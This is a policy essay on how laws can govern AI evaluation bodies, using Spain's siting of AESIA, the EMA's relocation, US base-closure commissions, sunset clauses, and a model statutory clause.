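A law can set how a government makes a decision without settling that decision permanently. It can prescribe how officials choose a site, expire so that legislators have to reconsider it, or let a minister choose the responsible body from those that meet certain conditions. In 2022, Spain used a prescribed procedure to choose a site for its new AI supervision agency.

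### How Spain chose A Coruña

Spain's budget act for 2022 authorized the government to set up the agency, known as AESIA, but didn't say where. In March 2022 the government issued Royal Decree 209/2022, which set a general procedure for choosing where to put national public bodies. The cabinet opens a search, and a commission publishes the selection criteria. Cities and regions then bid, the responsible ministry assesses the bids, the commission recommends a city and the cabinet decides.

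AESIA was the first body to go through this procedure. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), the official record of the decision, lists 16 bids, from large cities such as Barcelona and Zaragoza to the small town of Onda. The commission accepted two late bids because it could not rule out a fault in the government's website. The search took 12 weeks.

The ministry scored the bids on 21 criteria worth 87 points.

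| Group of criteria | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The locality | 48 | Transport, AI research, technology companies |
| The bidder's offer | 18 | Free building, help for staff who move |
| General aims | 12 | Regional balance, unemployment, depopulation |
| The agency's needs | 9 | Space and equipment |

Bids to host the agency had to include at least 400 square meters of space. A Coruña, a port in the northwestern region of Galicia, offered nearly five times that. It also promised families who moved there help with rent, school costs and dental bills. Its unemployment rate counted against it because it was below the national average, and the city did not promise to pay the cost of setting up the agency. None of the criteria measured how many qualified people would apply for a job there at a civil servant's salary, though a strong local university could earn a bid up to nine points.

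The ministry rated three bids excellent: A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. In a score table hosted by El Independiente de Granada, a local newspaper, Granada scored slightly higher than A Coruña on the general aims (12 points to 11.8) but lower on the building and equipment (7 to 9). The commission, made up of nine ministers and one junior minister, then recommended A Coruña. The cabinet, which included those nine ministers, approved the recommendation the same day. The decree required the government to publish its criteria and reasons, but it didn't give the choice to an independent body.

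Granada's city council and its university both challenged the decision in the Supreme Court (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). The court refused the council's request for interim relief because it saw no risk of irreversible harm, and it ruled against Granada about a year after the decision. The city's mayor called the judgment "unjust", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*. The article also reports the view that it is for the cabinet to make the final choice and give reasons for it. A losing city could get a hearing under the decree, but to win it would have had to show more than that it deserved a higher score.

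The building caused more trouble than the lawsuits. The scoring had given A Coruña top marks for La Terraza, a historic building in the city center that the state broadcaster RTVE had occupied since 1985 and was still using. The city and the ministry signed the handover in June 2024, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024). When the agency's staff moved to A Coruña in February 2025, they went into temporary rooms elsewhere. RTVE left La Terraza that October for premises with half as many studios, and it sued the city over how it was evicted (El Ideal Gallego's *RTVE lleva al juzgado al Gobierno local por su traslado* (2026)).

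It is hard to say whether the location has hurt recruitment. ESMARTCITY (2025) reports that the first employees worked from home before the office opened, so they could start without moving. AESIA (2026) was still publishing interview scores for permanent posts in June 2026, three and a half years after the choice of city. But competitions for public jobs are slow throughout Spain, and an office in Madrid might not have filled its posts any faster.

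The government has used the decree again for the space agency, which went to Seville, and in June 2026 for an authority that investigates transport accidents (Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026)). A later cabinet could presumably reopen the choice of A Coruña without a vote in parliament, though the city would have reason to object. The decree requires the state to return a donated building once it stops using it for the agreed purpose, so the state could not keep the building and sell it after a move.

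### Moving an agency that already has staff

AESIA had no employees when Spain chose its seat, whereas the European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, had about 900 in London when Britain voted to leave in 2016. Nineteen cities bid to host the agency. Before the decision, it asked its staff where they were willing to move, and warned that in some candidate cities it would keep fewer than 30% of them and could no longer function.

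Ministers from the other 27 countries voted in November 2017. Milan led the first two rounds, but the last round ended in a tie between Milan and Amsterdam, and Amsterdam won when the chair drew lots. Staff had rated Amsterdam among the more acceptable cities, but the agency still expected in 2018 to lose about 30% of its workforce. It cut back its work on guidelines and the publication of clinical trial data so that the remaining staff could keep assessing medicines. It moved to a temporary building in March 2019 and to its permanent one in January 2020, after the Dutch government had finished building it.

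The agency's old London offices cost it more than the move itself. It had signed a 25-year lease on them, worth about £500 million, with no right to leave before 2039. In February 2019 the English High Court refused to release it from the lease. The agency sublet the offices to WeWork, which filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States four years later, so the agency still risks having to pay rent on a building it cannot use.

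Such a move would probably do more harm to an AI evaluator than to the medicines agency, because developers already compete for the evaluator's testers, while few other employers wanted the specific skills of the agency's assessors.

Italy and the city of Milan sued over the choice of Amsterdam. The EU treaties let national governments agree among themselves on the seats of the EU's "institutions", such as the European Parliament, but the EU's Court of Justice held in July 2022 that this rule does not cover agencies. Parliament and the Council, acting together as the legislature, must decide where an agency goes, so the governments' vote and the drawing of lots had only political force. Amsterdam kept the agency because Parliament and the Council had named the city in a 2018 regulation, which the court upheld. On the same day, the court applied the same reasoning to the European Labour Authority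 in Bratislava.

The rulings changed how the EU chose the seat of its new anti-money-laundering authority. Nine cities bid, and representatives of Parliament and the Council questioned them in joint public hearings before choosing Frankfurt in a joint vote in February 2024. If the EU turned its AI Office into a separate agency, it would have to choose the seat in the same way, and Parliament could hold out for a different city from the one the Council preferred.

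### How the United States closed its military bases

Sixteen Spanish towns wanted to host AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. Choosing a place is harder when the chosen place will lose something, and the US Congress created a procedure for making that choice when closing military bases.

A 1977 law required the Defense Department to notify Congress and study the effects before closing any sizable base. Members whose districts were at risk used the time to organize opposition, and the department closed no major base for the next decade. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the country had too many bases. But each base had a few members who cared about it intensely, while the savings from closing it were spread over all taxpayers. Those members could trade their votes on other matters for help saving the base.

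Congress first tried a commission for military base closures in 1988. A 1990 act set the procedure for three rounds of closures in the 1990s and, with changes, one in 2005.

1. The Defense Department publishes a forecast of the forces it will need and the criteria for judging bases, with military value first.
2. The secretary of defense applies the criteria to every domestic base and publishes a list of closures.
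3. An independent commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, visits the bases and holds hearings. It may change the list only where the secretary departed substantially from the forecast or the criteria.
4. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and may send it back once for revision.
5. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list. If it does not, the department must carry out the closures.

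The last step reversed the advantage that local members had enjoyed. Suppose a list closes bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. Those 30 members could not offer amendments to save their bases one at a time, as they could with an ordinary bill. To reject the list, they needed a House majority, which meant persuading colleagues whose own bases were safe. They also needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without presenting its resolution to the president. Congress never rejected a list, and a House resolution to reject the 2005 list failed by 85 to 324.

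Members of Congress could still defend their districts in public. They testified and voted against the base-closure list, and most voters at home would forgive them for losing. Testifying was worthwhile because the commission was independent enough to change the list. In 2005 it removed a submarine base in Connecticut, a shipyard in Maine and an air base in South Dakota from the defense secretary's list.

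When Pennsylvania politicians and shipyard workers sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that judges could not review the president's approval of the base closure list. Nevada, by contrast, spent decades fighting Yucca Mountain in court after Congress abandoned its comparison of sites in 1987.

Congress has not authorized another round since 2005. The Defense Department asked for one in every budget from fiscal 2013 to 2018, estimating that about a fifth of its capacity was surplus, and Congress refused each time. The results of the 2005 round gave opponents a good argument. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the cost of that round had grown from $21 billion to about $35 billion, while expected net savings over 20 years had fallen by 72%, to $9.9 billion. Much of that round reorganized bases and moved units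 between them, which saves less than closing a base.

Distrust of presidents may also have contributed. After the 1995 round, Bill Clinton proposed to keep jobs at two large maintenance depots in Texas and California by having private contractors do the work there. Many Republicans thought he was protecting his votes in two big states by working around a list he was supposed to accept in full.

The procedure binds Congress very tightly once a round begins, but starting each round takes a new act, and a member who fears losing a base can vote against that act. A permanent schedule, with a commission every ten years unless Congress cancels it, would have been harder to avoid.

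Most members would like to win an evaluation laboratory, so the main danger is that a bill naming candidate sites would attract amendments adding a university or laboratory in each sponsor's state. A vote on the whole list, with no amendments allowed, would prevent this as well as it prevented members from saving military bases from closure.

### The case for temporary laws

Legislators can also limit how long a law lasts without changing its content. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, gave the best-known defense of the practice in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). When a danger is new, legislators have to act on poor information. A permanent law makes their first guess hard to correct, because changing it takes a new majority and a president's signature. A temporary law lets them act, watch what happens and decide again with better evidence, and a mistaken law expires unless they vote to renew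 it.

Gersen also argues that expiry shifts power toward the legislature. The executive usually knows more than Congress about how a program works and has little reason to volunteer bad news. If the program will end unless Congress renews it, officials have to come back and explain it. An expiry date also prevents a president from keeping a law in force indefinitely by vetoing its repeal.

This reasoning applies more strongly to AI evaluation than to most subjects, because legislators will probably know much more in three years about which tests predict harm.

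The objection to expiry dates is that renewal reopens the bargain to everyone, including people who have learned nothing new and want something else. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary provisions give lobbyists and legislators repeated occasions to trade favors. The US tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies kept lobbying for it, though the evidence on whether it worked changed little between extensions. A lobby would presumably pay less for a two-year law than for a ten-year one, so total spending need not rise. But uncertainty about renewal causes a further loss from which no one gains.

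Short terms also make an accidental lapse more likely. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time, a law that needs one renewal in ten years has a 90% chance of running without a gap, while a law that needs five has a 59% chance.

### The cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called the 2015 act here because CISA is also the federal cybersecurity agency) is a good test of both arguments, because it had wide support and a clear purpose. It lets companies share information about cyber threats with each other and the government. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the act limits companies' liability for sharing, exempts what they share from public records requests and preserves their legal privileges. Congress gave the act a ten-year term ending September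 30, 2025.

| Period | Status of the 2015 act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | Extended in the bill that ended the shutdown |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Extended in a spending bill |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Extended in a stopgap spending bill |

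At the start of December 2026 the act is in force, but only until December 11.

This gives some support to Gersen's argument, because the expiry date made legislators think about what had changed since 2015. The House's annual defense bill would extend the act through 2035 and update it with a definition of AI, new provisions on AI used for cybersecurity and a requirement that the government be able to share threat data in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A permanent act might have gone longer without such a review.

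Congress has reconsidered the act at length but has not yet written any of these lessons into it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) notes that the November 2025 extension made no substantive changes. The February extension changed only the expiry date.

The objection to sunsets has stronger support. The White House, industry and most members who had worked on the issue wanted a ten-year renewal of the cyber information sharing law. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held out for changes to address free speech concerns (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). Paul may be right about the problem, but he would have needed a majority to change a permanent act. The sunset let him seek those changes as a single chairman by withholding consent.

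The expiry date made matters worse because September 30 is the last day of the federal fiscal year, when Congress is most likely to be fighting over the budget. The act first lapsed because of a shutdown that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and Congress has since extended it through spending bills. The Senate passed the current stopgap 90 to 6 in August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*, but the vote is little evidence of support for the act itself because senators also wanted to avoid another shutdown.

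The lapses seem to have done limited harm. Computer Weekly reports that the 2025 gap had little apparent effect on data sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to repair the gap, and in February Congress made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. A company that shared information in October 2025 could not have known Congress would do this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) argues that the short renewals make it difficult for companies to plan.

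Another lapse could matter more now because it could affect Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse, which brings together companies and agencies to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the program depends on the act's protections and would be "fundamentally at risk" without them. The president created Gold Eagle by order, but an order cannot provide protection from lawsuits, so the program depends on the act, which expires in six days.

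Two bills would end the cycle for nine years by extending the act to 2035. One is the House's defense bill, whose extension 35 business associations support. The Senate had not begun debating its own defense bill by November, after a vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 in July over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The other is the draft Great American AI Act, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

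Under that draft, companies' protection for sharing threat data would last until 2035, but CAISI's section and the ban on state laws about AI development would last only three years. Developers would want the ban renewed and safety groups would want CAISI's section renewed, so each side could refuse to renew the other's provision without a concession on its own. The two sides would have to repeat the trade that produced the draft, perhaps under a different president.

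A legislature that mainly wants to learn how a law is working can require a review without setting an expiry date, as the EU's AI Act does. This removes the pressure that Gersen values, because legislators can ignore the report and the law stays in force. A middle course is to set an expiry date only for the provisions most likely to become outdated, and to specify what applies if legislators don't replace them in time.

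### Letting a minister choose the body

A designation power defines a task in law and lets a minister decide who performs it. The act sets conditions for the body or site, and the minister can replace it if it no longer meets them.

The American power grid has worked this way for 20 years. In 2005, after the blackout of 2003, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. The law requires the organization to be competent and independent of the companies that own and operate the grid, but does not name it. In 2006 the commission certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which the industry had founded decades earlier. The commission reviews the corporation's performance every five years and could in theory certify another organization, but no other has the staff or the knowledge, so the threat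 of replacement is weak. The same would be true of AI evaluation in most countries, where one institute employs nearly everyone in government who can do the work.

A designation can achieve little if the government later drops the scheme, as happened under Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017. The act let ministers designate a regulator to check that pornography websites verified their users' ages. They chose the British Board of Film Classification in February 2018, and the board hired staff and wrote guidance. In October 2019 the government dropped the scheme before the duties on websites had begun. The act let ministers decide when its main provisions would take effect, so they could abandon the scheme with a statement even though they had needed Parliament's approval to start it.

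A designation power needs conditions to be useful, because a bare "shall designate" clause would let a commerce secretary hand CAISI's work to an office of three people. The Great American AI Act draft has a good model in its rules for private auditors. CAISI could revoke an auditor's license for a material failure of independence, for breaking the rules or for using obsolete methods. The last ground is unusual and sensible, since even an honest, well-funded evaluator can be three years out of date. The draft applies no such test to CAISI itself.

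### A clause that uses all three

The following clause for an American evaluator combines a procedure, an expiry date and a power to designate. The numbers are only illustrations.

> (a) The Secretary of Commerce shall designate one federal body to evaluate frontier models. The body must employ at least 50 technical evaluators, have access to rooms approved for classified work and have no financial interest in any developer. (b) The Secretary may replace the body, or move its main site, only after an independent panel has compared at least three candidates under published criteria and recommended one. The Secretary shall accept the recommendation or reject it as a whole, and shall publish the reasons. The existing body continues its work until its successor meets the conditions in (a). (c) The computing threshold in this Act expires on June 30, 2031. If Congress has not replaced it by then,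 the Secretary shall set a new threshold by rule, and the old one applies until that rule takes effect.

A secretary who disliked the evaluator's findings might want to give its work to a small, friendly office, but that office would not qualify under (a). If the secretary tried to move the evaluator to a distant city so that its staff would resign, (b) would require a comparison first, and the panel could ask the staff how many would move, as the medicines agency did. Rejecting the panel's recommendation would leave the evaluator where it was. Testing would continue by default, whereas inaction in the base-closure procedure let the closures go ahead.

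Paragraph (c) applies the lesson of the 2015 act. The date falls six months into a new Congress, well away from the end of the fiscal year. If that Congress deadlocks, developers still have a threshold to follow, and an opponent gains nothing by delaying until the date passes. Congress would feel less pressure to act than under a true sunset, because the secretary could act instead, but that is a smaller loss than a month in which no model legally counts as a frontier model.

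The panel is the hardest part to get right. If the secretary appoints its members, it will resemble the Spanish commission, in which ministers advised themselves. Congress could instead require the secretary to choose from people nominated by the National Academies of Sciences, and give the panel a few months to report before it dissolves. After *Trump v. Slaughter* the president might still be able to dismiss its members. But the president would have less time to do so if the panel sat for only a few months, and under (b) dismissing it would only keep the existing evaluator in place.

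The clause also has a gap that its drafters would need to close. If Congress cut the evaluating body's budget until it had only 30 evaluators, neither it nor any other body would meet the conditions in (a), and a secretary could stop the work by saying that no lawful candidate existed. An added sentence would prevent this if it kept the current body in place whenever no candidate qualifies and required the secretary to tell Congress how many evaluators that body lacks.
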